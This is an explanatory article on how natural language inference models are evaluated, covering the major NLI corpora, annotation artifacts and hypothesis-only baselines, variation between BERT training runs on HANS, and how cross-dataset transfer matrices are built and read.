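# In-domain accuracy and cross-dataset transfer as evidence of what a natural language inference model has learned

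## The inference task, its main corpora and the usual way of scoring models

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if it makes the hypothesis false, and *neutral* if it does neither. Older papers call the task "recognizing textual entailment", and many use only two labels, entailment and everything else.

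A standard example comes from Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, who gave it to the crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) writing their corpus. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field." One hypothesis goes with each label:

- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
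- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

These labels depend on background knowledge and assumptions as well as logic. The entailment holds only for a reader who knows that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors. The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same photo, as the instructions framed the task, because two dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch.

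This looseness is deliberate. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first public competition on the task for PASCAL, a European research network. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), they defined entailment by what people would typically infer, given ordinary background knowledge. Their annotators accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. For example, one text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The pair counts as entailment even though the cardinal could in theory have been badly wounded that May and died in 1994. Under the wording that became standard, quoted in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".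 Logical entailment is stricter because it requires the hypothesis to hold in every situation in which the premise holds.

The correct answers in an NLI corpus are human judgements, and people do not always agree on them. Relying on judgement also leaves some room to set the boundaries between labels differently, so the same label can mean slightly different things in different corpora.

### How a model gets its score

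An NLI corpus consists of labelled premise–hypothesis pairs divided into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation (or development) set to compare settings and keep the test set for the final score. The division stops a model from scoring well by memory. In the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, for example, no photo caption appears in more than one part. But all three parts come from the same source and the same procedure, so they do not differ in kind.

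Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model's label matches the gold label, the answer the corpus treats as right. For their test set, Bowman and colleagues collected five labels per pair, one from the worker who wrote the hypothesis and four from other workers. They used the label chosen by at least three of the five workers as the gold label. About 2% of the pairs they checked had no such majority, and they left those out of their experiments.

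A model's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. The chance baseline is the expected accuracy of random guessing, which is 33.3% with three equally likely labels and 50% with two. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. The two baselines are nearly equal when the labels are balanced, but can differ widely when they are not. Merging labels also changes the baseline. On the three-label corpus of Bowman and colleagues, the majority-class baseline is 34.3%, but it rises to 66% if neutral and contradiction are merged into a single "not entailment" label. An accuracy of 70% would therefore be impressive with three labels but only 4 points above the baseline with two. On a small test set, a score slightly above the baseline may also be due to chance. The organisers of the 2005 competition calculated that, with 800 balanced pairs, a system needed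 an accuracy above 53.5% to beat guessing at the 5% significance level.

Researchers usually apply a model to the task by fine-tuning or prompting. In fine-tuning, they take a model that has already learned from large amounts of general text (a pretrained model) and train it further on labelled examples of one task. In prompting, they leave the model unchanged and describe the task in words, with either no solved examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) prompt large language models with each premise-hypothesis pair as a multiple-choice question. They compute the probability the model gives each answer letter and count the most probable letter as the model's answer.

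### Eight corpora that recur

SNLI, short for Stanford Natural Language Inference, takes nearly all its premises from Flickr30k, a collection of photo captions written by earlier crowd workers. About 2,500 new workers wrote hypotheses, one per label for each caption, without seeing the photo. This procedure produced nearly balanced labels and plain sentences about visible scenes, with premises averaging about 14 words. It also introduced annotation artifacts, which are writing habits that let a model predict the label without any inference.

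*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) kept this procedure almost unchanged but replaced the captions with text from ten genres of American English to create MultiNLI, or MNLI. The training set and the *matched* test set cover five genres: fiction, government documents, articles from *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. The *mismatched* test set covers the other five: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, and *Verbatim*, a source of short pieces on language for general readers.

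It is easy to read too much into MultiNLI's mismatched score, because the matched and mismatched sections differ only in the source of their premises. The hypotheses were elicited in the same way for both, from the same pool of 387 workers. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language tasks with a public leaderboard, calls the matched section "in-domain" and the mismatched one "cross-domain". But if in-domain accuracy means accuracy on held-out examples from the corpus that supplied the training data, both scores are in-domain.

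Other corpora began with existing material. For the 2005 competition, annotators built pairs around practical uses of inference such as answering questions. Given the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a news sentence about a visit by "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon", they wrote the hypothesis that Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister. The organisers then removed about a third of the pairs as disputed or doubtful, so the remaining examples are cleaner than those a working system would meet. Wang and colleagues merged the data from the first, second, third and fifth competitions in the series and reduced all labels to two, creating the dataset researchers now call RTE.

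SICK controls its sentences more tightly. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, wanted to test whether systems could work out the meaning of a sentence from its parts, without names or idioms interfering. They started from descriptions of photos and short videos. *The SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) dataset for relatedness and entailment* describes three steps: simplifying the original sentences, turning each into up to three new ones with chosen properties, and pairing the results with the simplified originals. Crowd workers labelled the pairs.

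SciTail (Khot, Sabharwal and Clark, 2018) uses texts that were not originally written with entailment in mind. Khot and colleagues turned school science questions and their correct answers into statements, which serve as hypotheses. The premises are sentences that a search system retrieved from a large body of web text. For the statement that plant stems carry water through a system of tubes, one retrieved sentence describes hollow tubes in the wood of trees, and entails it. Another tells the reader to push a cut stem into some tubing, and does not. Contradictions were rare in a pilot, so the only labels are "entails" and "neutral". Khot and colleagues also dropped sentences that gave partial support, and kept only those on which at least four of five workers agreed. The "neutral" label therefore covers clearly unrelated sentences and excludes those that come close to entailing the hypothesis.

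ANLI and HANS are challenge sets, designed to defeat existing models or a particular shortcut. To build ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) had crowd workers try to fool a live model. Each worker received a passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis, saw the model's prediction, and tried again until the model got it wrong or the attempts ran out (five in the first round, ten after that). Other workers then checked that the model was wrong. There were three rounds, each against a stronger model. The training set includes hypotheses that the model got right, but the validation and test sets contain only confirmed errors. The models used to collect the data therefore score low by design, and their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary text.

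HANS tests whether a model treats shared words as a sign of entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates, with hypotheses made from words in the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." A model that always answers "entailment" when the words match will score 50%, which is chance, so accuracy on each half is far more informative than overall accuracy. HANS has two labels because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for such pairs. To test a three-label model, McCoy and colleagues take its top label and count both neutral and contradiction as "not entailment".

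WANLI is the only one of the eight corpora in which a language model wrote both sentences. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, selected MultiNLI pairs on which a model's predictions had fluctuated during training. They gave each pair, with four similar ones, to GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, and had it continue the pattern. For example, from a pair about a 5 percent chance of no defects and a 95 percent chance of having one, it produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied." After an automatic filter, crowd workers labelled the new pairs and could revise them, but they revised only 3.5% of the final examples. The labels were not balanced, so contradictions make up about 15% of the corpus, and always answering "neutral" scores 48% on the test set.

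| Corpus | Source of the premises | Origin of the hypotheses | Pairs (training / validation / test) | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | Crowd workers, one per label | 550,152 / 10,000 / 10,000 | 3 |
| MultiNLI | Ten genres of written and spoken English | Crowd workers, one per label | 392,702 / 20,000 / 20,000 | 3 |
| SICK | Photo and video captions, simplified or altered | The same captions, simplified or altered | About 9,840 in all | 3 |
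| RTE (GLUE version) | News and Wikipedia | Annotators, often from questions or search queries | About 2,500 / 280 / 3,000 | 2 |
| SciTail | Web sentences | Science questions joined to their answers | 23,596 / 1,304 / 2,126 | 2 (no contradiction) |
| ANLI | Wikipedia; later also news, fiction, speech and how-to texts | Crowd workers trying to fool a model | 162,865 / 3,200 / 3,200 | 3 |
| WANLI | GPT-3, imitating MultiNLI | GPT-3, with light revision by crowd workers | 102,885 / none / 5,000 | 3 |
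| HANS | Templates | Templates | 30,000, for testing only | 2 |

These eight corpora are not fully independent. SNLI and SICK both draw on captions of Flickr photos. MultiNLI follows SNLI's procedure, WANLI was built from MultiNLI, and ANLI's third round takes some of its passages from the RTE training data. Testing a model on a corpus other than the one it was trained on may therefore involve a large change in the data or very little.

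### What a score of 90% leaves open

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model from Google, on the SNLI training set. The model then labelled 90.4% of the held-out SNLI test pairs correctly. With about 10,000 test pairs, the sampling error is only roughly 0.6 points either way. This accuracy appears comparable to human performance. When Bowman and colleagues checked their corpus, a single annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, and that figure is inflated because each annotator's vote helped decide the gold label.

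Such a score supports the narrow claim that the model will label about nine in ten new pairs correctly if they are made the same way as SNLI's. It does not establish that the model has learned to tell what follows from what. If the model had learned this, it should also do well on other corpora built for the same task, at least where their labels mean the same thing. The narrow claim implies nothing about those corpora, so accuracy on a corpus other than the training corpus, called transfer accuracy, is worth measuring as a test of the broader claim.

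The difference matters outside research because hardly anyone there needs photo captions sorted into three classes. Liu and colleagues list two practical uses for NLI models: verifying candidate answers in question answering, and checking whether a generated summary is faithful to the facts. In the summary case, the premise is a source document, which may run to many paragraphs, and the hypothesis is a machine-written sentence. Neither looks much like the text in SNLI, so anyone who picks a fact-checking model by its SNLI score is relying on the broad claim.

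In-domain scores are no longer a usual part of announcing new models, but researchers still use them. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the papers announcing large language models, only GPT-3's had reported an NLI result. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of networks that send each input through only a few of their parts, still used held-out accuracy on MultiNLI and RTE, under the GLUE rules, as a measure of performance.

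## Why a held-out test split overstates competence

A model can label many SNLI pairs correctly without working out what follows from what, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the labels in them. The test pairs come from the same pool of workers as the training pairs and contain the same clues, so a held-out score mixes skill at inference with skill at spotting clues.

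### How writing habits turn into accuracy

Workers who write one hypothesis per label for hundreds of captions fall into routines. They can quickly write an entailment by making the caption vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a neutral hypothesis, they can add a purpose or detail that the caption leaves out. For a contradiction, they can deny the caption or say that everyone in it is asleep. The resulting labels are good, but each routine is specific to one label and produces its own typical words.

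Some of these routines probably came from the instructions. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) points to the example about two dogs in a field that every SNLI worker saw. Its entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors", and its neutral one adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Both patterns are common in the finished corpus. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) likewise argues that annotators' biases in crowdsourced language datasets generally start in the instructions the datasets' creators write.

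Dividing SNLI by caption left the same annotator habits in the training, development and test sets. If "nobody" signals contradiction in the training set, it also does so in the test set. Using this signal reduces a model's errors during training, so training strengthens the model's reliance on it. At test time, the signal produces correct answers that count towards the score. The model isn't penalized at either stage for ignoring the premise on those pairs.

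Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, recommend keeping the test set's writers out of the training set, but their results suggest that this would do little to correct the overstatement on MultiNLI. In their version of the corpus, 380 people had written 402,517 examples. Adding each writer's identity to BERT's input raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%, so personal style carries some information. But on writers absent from the training set, BERT's accuracy sometimes fell, by up to 5 points, and sometimes rose. For the five most prolific writers, moving some of their examples into the training set barely changed the results, which suggests that some people just write harder examples. (On OpenBookQA, a question-answering dataset in the same study, accuracy on new writers fell by as much as 23 points.) The habits that matter in MultiNLI are probably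 shared by most writers, so a test set from new writers would contain them too.

### Predicting the label without the premise

Researchers use a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained without the premises, to measure how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels. "The man is sleeping" is true of some photos and false of others, so if the hypotheses contain no clues to the labels, the classifier should do no better than always giving the most common label.

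Two groups ran this test in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and adjacent word pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues changed InferSent, a neural network then competitive on SNLI, to read only the hypothesis. They applied it to ten datasets, including four of the corpora described above.

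| Corpus | Majority class | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% (validation set) |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% (validation set) |
| SciTail | 60.0% | not tested | 66.6% |
| SICK | 56.9% | not tested | 56.9% |

The hypothesis-only classifier beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. The gains were large on SNLI and MultiNLI, where workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. On SICK, the classifier gave every pair the most common label. Clues to the label can also appear in automatically generated data. The second-largest gain, 21 points, came on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from existing linguistic annotations. The classifier scored 86.6% on it, while the best published model that also used the premise had scored 80.6%.

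A classifier could score 67% on SNLI with clues to the label in only half of the pairs, rather than two thirds, because it would still get about a third of its guesses right on the rest. If the clues were perfectly reliable, its score would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 33.3%, or about 67%. The same calculation for MultiNLI's matched section gives clues in about 31% of the pairs.

To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that occur with one label much more often than their overall frequencies would predict. In SNLI, "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment. Modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" and clauses giving a cause or purpose indicate neutral. "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" indicate contradiction, the last because it conflicts with almost anything a person in a photo might be doing. "Cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because so many of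 the captions describe dogs. Hypothesis length is another clue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer.

Most of these clues are rare. None of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so a classifier has to combine many clues to reach 67% accuracy. A rare clue can still be decisive where it occurs. The 2025 paper *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* found that every hypothesis in its data containing "nobody is" was a contradiction.

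Researchers differ on whether all such patterns are defects. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the strict view that, in any language understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. No single word should settle the answer, because a word's effect depends on the rest of the text. Gururangan and colleagues are more cautious about removing the examples involved. Knowing that a dog is an animal is part of inference, and a model that never sees examples of this kind may fail to learn it. Deleting examples can also create new clues. For example, removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word point to the other two labels.

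### Whether models that see the premise use the clues

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a model could exploit the clues, but a model that reads both sentences may not need to. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. They scored three ordinary NLI models on both parts. The best, a neural network called DIIN, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI's matched section, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

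Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual vocabulary or doubtful labels. DIIN also got most of the hard pairs right, which is some evidence against heavy reliance, since a model that used only fastText's clues would get nearly all of them wrong.

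Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran a more direct test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. For 300 of these, they rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, contradicts it. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would still predict the old label.

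RoBERTa, a later model similar in design to BERT, predicted the new label for about 73% of the edited pairs, compared with 91% accuracy on the ordinary test set. The word-counting model did so for 16%. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise, though less successfully when the clues suggested the wrong label. It did worst on pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment, with 42% correct, although there were only 50 such pairs.

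Srikanth and Rudinger call a strong hypothesis-only score a warning sign that models might be neglecting the premise, but not proof that they are. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, a 2023 follow-up covering more tasks and datasets, found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on clues in just one part of the input, depending on the task and the data. For SNLI, the most likely reading of the two experiments is that models use the premise but also get some extra correct answers from clues in the hypothesis.

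A low hypothesis-only score does not guarantee a clean corpus either, because some clues only appear when the premise and hypothesis are compared. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can exploit that pattern without the hypothesis-only score revealing it, since the hypothesis-only classifier never sees the premise.

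The check also works only if the classifier has been trained on the corpus's hypotheses and so could have learned their quirks. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a corpus for testing knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores between 21% and 29% for two versions of Google's language model Gemma 3. F1 combines how many pairs of each label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. *SEA-NLI* treats these scores, which are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, as evidence that the corpus is robust against simple artifacts. But without a premise, the sensible answer for a model that has not had this training is nearly always "neutral". With balanced labels, always answering "neutral" gives an average F1 of about 17%. One might therefore expect a model working from a prompt alone to score in the twenties, whether or not the corpus has artifacts.

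### Artifacts in hypotheses written by language models

Language models now write some NLI data in place of crowd workers, and the labels in that data are even easier to predict from the hypothesis alone. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's captions and instructions to several language models and kept the hypotheses from GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B. BERT trained on the hypotheses alone scored 72% on the human-written ones, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's.

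Bad labels do not explain this. When Proebsting and Poliak checked a sample of 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. But GPT-4's examples were extremely repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. A longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), reports that a classifier looking for ten words was right more than 60% of the time on each model's hypotheses. On SNLI, a ten-word classifier barely beat the majority class.

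The language models also reused wording from the instructions, much as the crowd workers had. The instructions' example of a contradiction has pets sitting on a couch, and both "sitting" and "couch" became signs of contradiction in Mistral's output. "Couch" is also a sign of contradiction in SNLI, where 81% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions. The crowd workers' and language models' hypotheses share enough patterns that BERT, trained only on SNLI's hypotheses, scored 88% on GPT-4's.

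Proebsting and Poliak deliberately studied unfiltered output, whereas most builders of such datasets filter or revise what the model writes. Artifacts in generated data also don't necessarily make a model trained on it worse than one trained on human writing. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned the small language model Llama-2-7B to write examples in the style of MultiNLI. In 3.9% of its entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis came from the premise, compared with 1.6% in MultiNLI. But such overlap was also more common with the other two labels, so it predicted entailment only slightly better than in MultiNLI.

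They then trained NLI models further on the new examples and tested them on HANS, where overlap is misleading in half of the pairs. HANS accuracy did not consistently fall, although further training on original MultiNLI examples usually gave better results. Finally, Zhang and Pavlick selected examples so that every one with overlap was labelled entailment. Accuracy on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads then dropped towards zero, which is good evidence that a strong enough artifact in the training data causes a model to rely on it.

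### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how much a test score can leave out. Suppose that 60% of the items in a corpus contain a cue that points to the right label 95% of the time. Model A ignores the cue and infers the right label for 86% of all items. Model B follows the cue wherever it appears and infers the right label for 72.5% of the remaining items. Now suppose that both models are tested on a second corpus, where the cue is just as common but points to the right label only one time in three, no better than chance.

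| | Items with the cue (60%) | Items without it (40%) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original corpus | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Model B, original corpus | 95% | 72.5% | 86% |
| Model A, second corpus | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Model B, second corpus | 33.3% | 72.5% | 49% |

On the original corpus, B scores 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 72.5% = 86%, the same as A. On the second, it scores 0.6 × 33.3% + 0.4 × 72.5% = 49%. A larger test set from the original corpus would not distinguish the two models, because their expected scores are identical. Scoring items with and without the cue separately would distinguish them, but only if someone already knew what the cue was. Choosing the higher-scoring model could even mean choosing the wrong one. If the cue were right 97% of the time, B would beat A on the original corpus, 87.2% to 86%.

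How far B's accuracy falls depends on the cue. In a corpus without the cue, B would have to rely on inference for every example and would score 72.5%. If the cue were present but always pointed to the wrong label, B would score 29%.

The numbers are invented, but the strength of the cue is realistic. A classifier that used the cue where it applied and guessed otherwise would score about 70%, close to what hypothesis-only models achieve on SNLI.

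### One hundred copies of BERT

Models A and B could even come from the same training recipe. The clearest evidence comes from HANS, in which McCoy and colleagues test three kinds of overlap that a model might use as shortcuts to the label "entailment":

- Lexical overlap: all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise.
- Subsequence: the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not entail it.
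- Constituent: the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but does not entail it.

Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick count 2,380 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, and about 90% of them are entailments. Only 241 of the more than 390,000 training pairs contradict the rule that such overlap means entailment.

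McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on this training set. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top that picks the label. The table gives their accuracy on MultiNLI and on some of the HANS pairs whose correct label is "not entailment".

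| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched validation set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 66.2% | 19% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |
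| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 13% |

On MultiNLI, the copies were nearly interchangeable. Any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the validation pairs on average, and all 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. Yet one copy got every swapped pair wrong, while another got about two thirds right. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their MultiNLI scores.

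The random choices in training made little difference on some kinds of pairs. Every copy failed on passives, and nearly all did badly on the subsequence and constituent pairs. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained for three passes through the data, but *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) notes that training for more than ten significantly improves BERT's results on HANS. Their averages therefore describe one common way of training BERT and may not show the best that BERT can learn from MultiNLI.

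D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. They contrast this with a more familiar cause of failure, training data that favour the wrong behaviour. For example, surgeons sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, so a model trained on photos of lesions does better if it uses the ink as a cue. That kind of flaw alone should make models trained in the same way fail in the same way, as the copies of BERT do on passives. Their results on swapped sentences vary widely because the training data leave several solutions about equally good, and arbitrary details of the run determine which one the model learns.

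D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with a larger version of the model and also varied the pretraining seed. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained copies 20 times on MultiNLI, and the 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched test set. The rank correlation between the models' MultiNLI and HANS scores was 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.27), where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. MultiNLI accuracy correlated more strongly with results on some other tests, with correlations of about 0.4 for pairs containing spelling errors.

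These correlations compare models whose MultiNLI scores lie within one point of each other. They imply that small differences in the in-domain score are nearly useless for predicting HANS results, and that a HANS result from one training run describes only that run, not the training recipe. They don't rule out that a model with 90% MultiNLI accuracy is more likely to pass HANS than one with 70%.

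### What the in-domain score does measure

The held-out score still supports a narrow claim about accuracy on new pairs made in the same way, which D'Amour and colleagues describe as a kind of contract about a model's average performance. The estimate is sound if the test pairs are a fair sample and researchers have not tuned their models to them. The clues will still work on such pairs, so relying on them there is legitimate.

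Held-out testing also detects memorisation, as intended. One of the first classifiers that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI labelled 99.7% of the training pairs correctly but only 78.2% of the test pairs.

The score can also understate a model's ability on some examples. All 100 copies of BERT gave the same 526 MultiNLI pairs a label that differed from the gold label. McCoy, Min and Linzen judged some of those gold labels to be wrong, so a model that inferred perfectly would lose points on those pairs.

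In the invented example, model B's held-out score of 86% is a correct forecast of its accuracy on new items from the original corpus. But it overstates how well B infers by 13.5 points, because B gets only 72.5% right when it has no cue to follow.

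## How a transfer matrix is built and read

Testing Model B on the second corpus would reveal its weakness even if nobody knew what the cue was. Testing on other corpora can therefore expose shortcuts that nobody has thought to look for. Researchers who test systematically across corpora arrange the results in a transfer matrix, a table with one row for each training corpus and one column for each test corpus.

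### Origins in image recognition

The best-known early example comes from computer vision. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, asked whether the photo collections used in object recognition represented the visual world or only themselves. They complained that virtually no papers trained a system on one collection and tested it on another. So they took six collections with labelled cars and people, trained separate classifiers on each, and tested every classifier on all six. Each car classifier was trained on 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without, so differences in the amount of training data could not explain the results.

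They summarised each row with two numbers. "Self" is the classifier's score on test pictures from its own collection, and "mean others" is its average score on the other five. For cars, self averaged 53.4 and mean others 27.5. (These are average precision scores, which reach 100 if the classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one.) The most extreme case was the classifier trained on Caltech-101, where a single object usually fills the middle of the picture. It scored 96.9 on its own collection and averaged 26.7 on the others.

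Torralba and Efros put part of the blame on the datasets. They argued that if every "car" in a collection is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car.

They also trained a classifier to name the collection a picture came from. With twelve collections, it was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated this second experiment, but not the matrix, with modern networks and much larger collections. Their network picked the right one of three collections for 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. As a control, they drew all the supposed collections from a single real one, and the network could then do little except memorise individual pictures. Real collections therefore differ systematically, but the differences need not do any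 harm. A transfer matrix measures that harm directly, whereas this experiment does not, since a model could easily tell photo captions from government reports and still judge entailment equally well in both.

### Filling in the cells

To build a matrix for NLI, a researcher chooses several corpora with compatible labels, trains one model on each by the same recipe, and tests every model on every test set. A(i, j) is the accuracy of the model trained on corpus i and tested on corpus j. The diagonal cells, where i = j, hold the in-domain scores, and the rest hold transfer accuracies. Three corpora require three training runs and yield six transfer accuracies. Each row shows how one model performs across the test sets, while each column compares models trained on different corpora on the same test set.

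Many published matrices have gaps. HANS has no training set, and RTE has only about 2,500 training pairs, so researchers often use such corpora only as test columns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, for instance, used SICK only for testing. Other tables have a single training corpus and one row per model. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) includes such a table, with seven language models trained on 32 SNLI examples and tested on SNLI and seven other datasets. A reader can compare the models, but cannot tell how well any of them would have done on MultiNLI after training on it.

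Some rows combine several training corpora. The columns for those corpora are then all in-domain, so only tests from outside the mixture measure transfer. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained T5, a language model from Google, on MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI together. They tested it on eleven outside datasets about whether a text is consistent with its source. On a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100, the largest version of T5 averaged 85.7 after training on the mixture and 83.7 after training on WANLI, the best single corpus of the three. But the mixture has more than six times as many training pairs as WANLI, so the gain could come from the amount of data as well as its variety.

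A model prompted without solved examples has no training corpus for the task, so its row has no diagonal cell. One can still compare it column by column with models fine-tuned on each corpus. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) treat the source of any solved examples in the prompt as the training corpus. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 four examples at a time from three MultiNLI genres. Its average F1 score was 87.0 when the examples came from the same genre as the test pair and 86.0 when they came from another, so the choice of genre made little difference.

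### Source drop and target gap

There are two natural ways to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from corpus i to corpus j:

- Source drop: A(i, i) − A(i, j), the model's score at home minus its score on the new corpus.
- Target gap: A(j, j) − A(i, j), the score of a model trained on the new corpus minus the score of the model that moved there.

Calderon and colleagues, who call the second measure "target drop", use an invented example to show how far the two measures can differ. A model trained on corpus A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so its source drop is 15 points in each case. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C. The target drop is therefore 5 points for B and −5 for C. On C, the model trained on A beats the model trained on C, even though it scores 15 points lower there than on A.

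A little algebra connects the two measures:

source drop = target gap + [A(i, i) − A(j, j)]

The term in brackets is the difference between two in-domain scores, so it doesn't measure transfer. It is large when the new test is harder than the old one, or when the new corpus is hard to learn from for some other reason. The source drop adds this difference to the accuracy lost by training on a corpus other than the one being tested. The target gap compares two models on the same test, so the test's difficulty largely cancels out.

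The source drop is still the right number for estimating how far a model's published score will exceed its accuracy on other text. The target gap is better for judging what a model has carried over from its training corpus. In the same year as Torralba and Efros's matrix, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, described a version of the target gap based on error rates, the "transfer loss", as the standard measure in research on adapting models to new domains. They used it to evaluate classifiers that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative.

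Test difficulty can account for most of the source drop. Calderon and colleagues trained models on each of five MultiNLI genres and tested them on the other four. Differences between in-domain scores explained 83% of the variation in source drops but only 6% of the variation in target gaps. The 83% is partly arithmetic, because the in-domain difference is one of the two components of the source drop, but it could not be so high if the target gaps had varied much. A large source drop among these genres therefore mostly meant that the new genre was harder. Calderon and colleagues suspect that studies of challenge sets, which usually report only source drops, make models look less robust than they are. But the MultiNLI genres share one set of writers and instructions, and target gaps between separately built corpora can be much larger.

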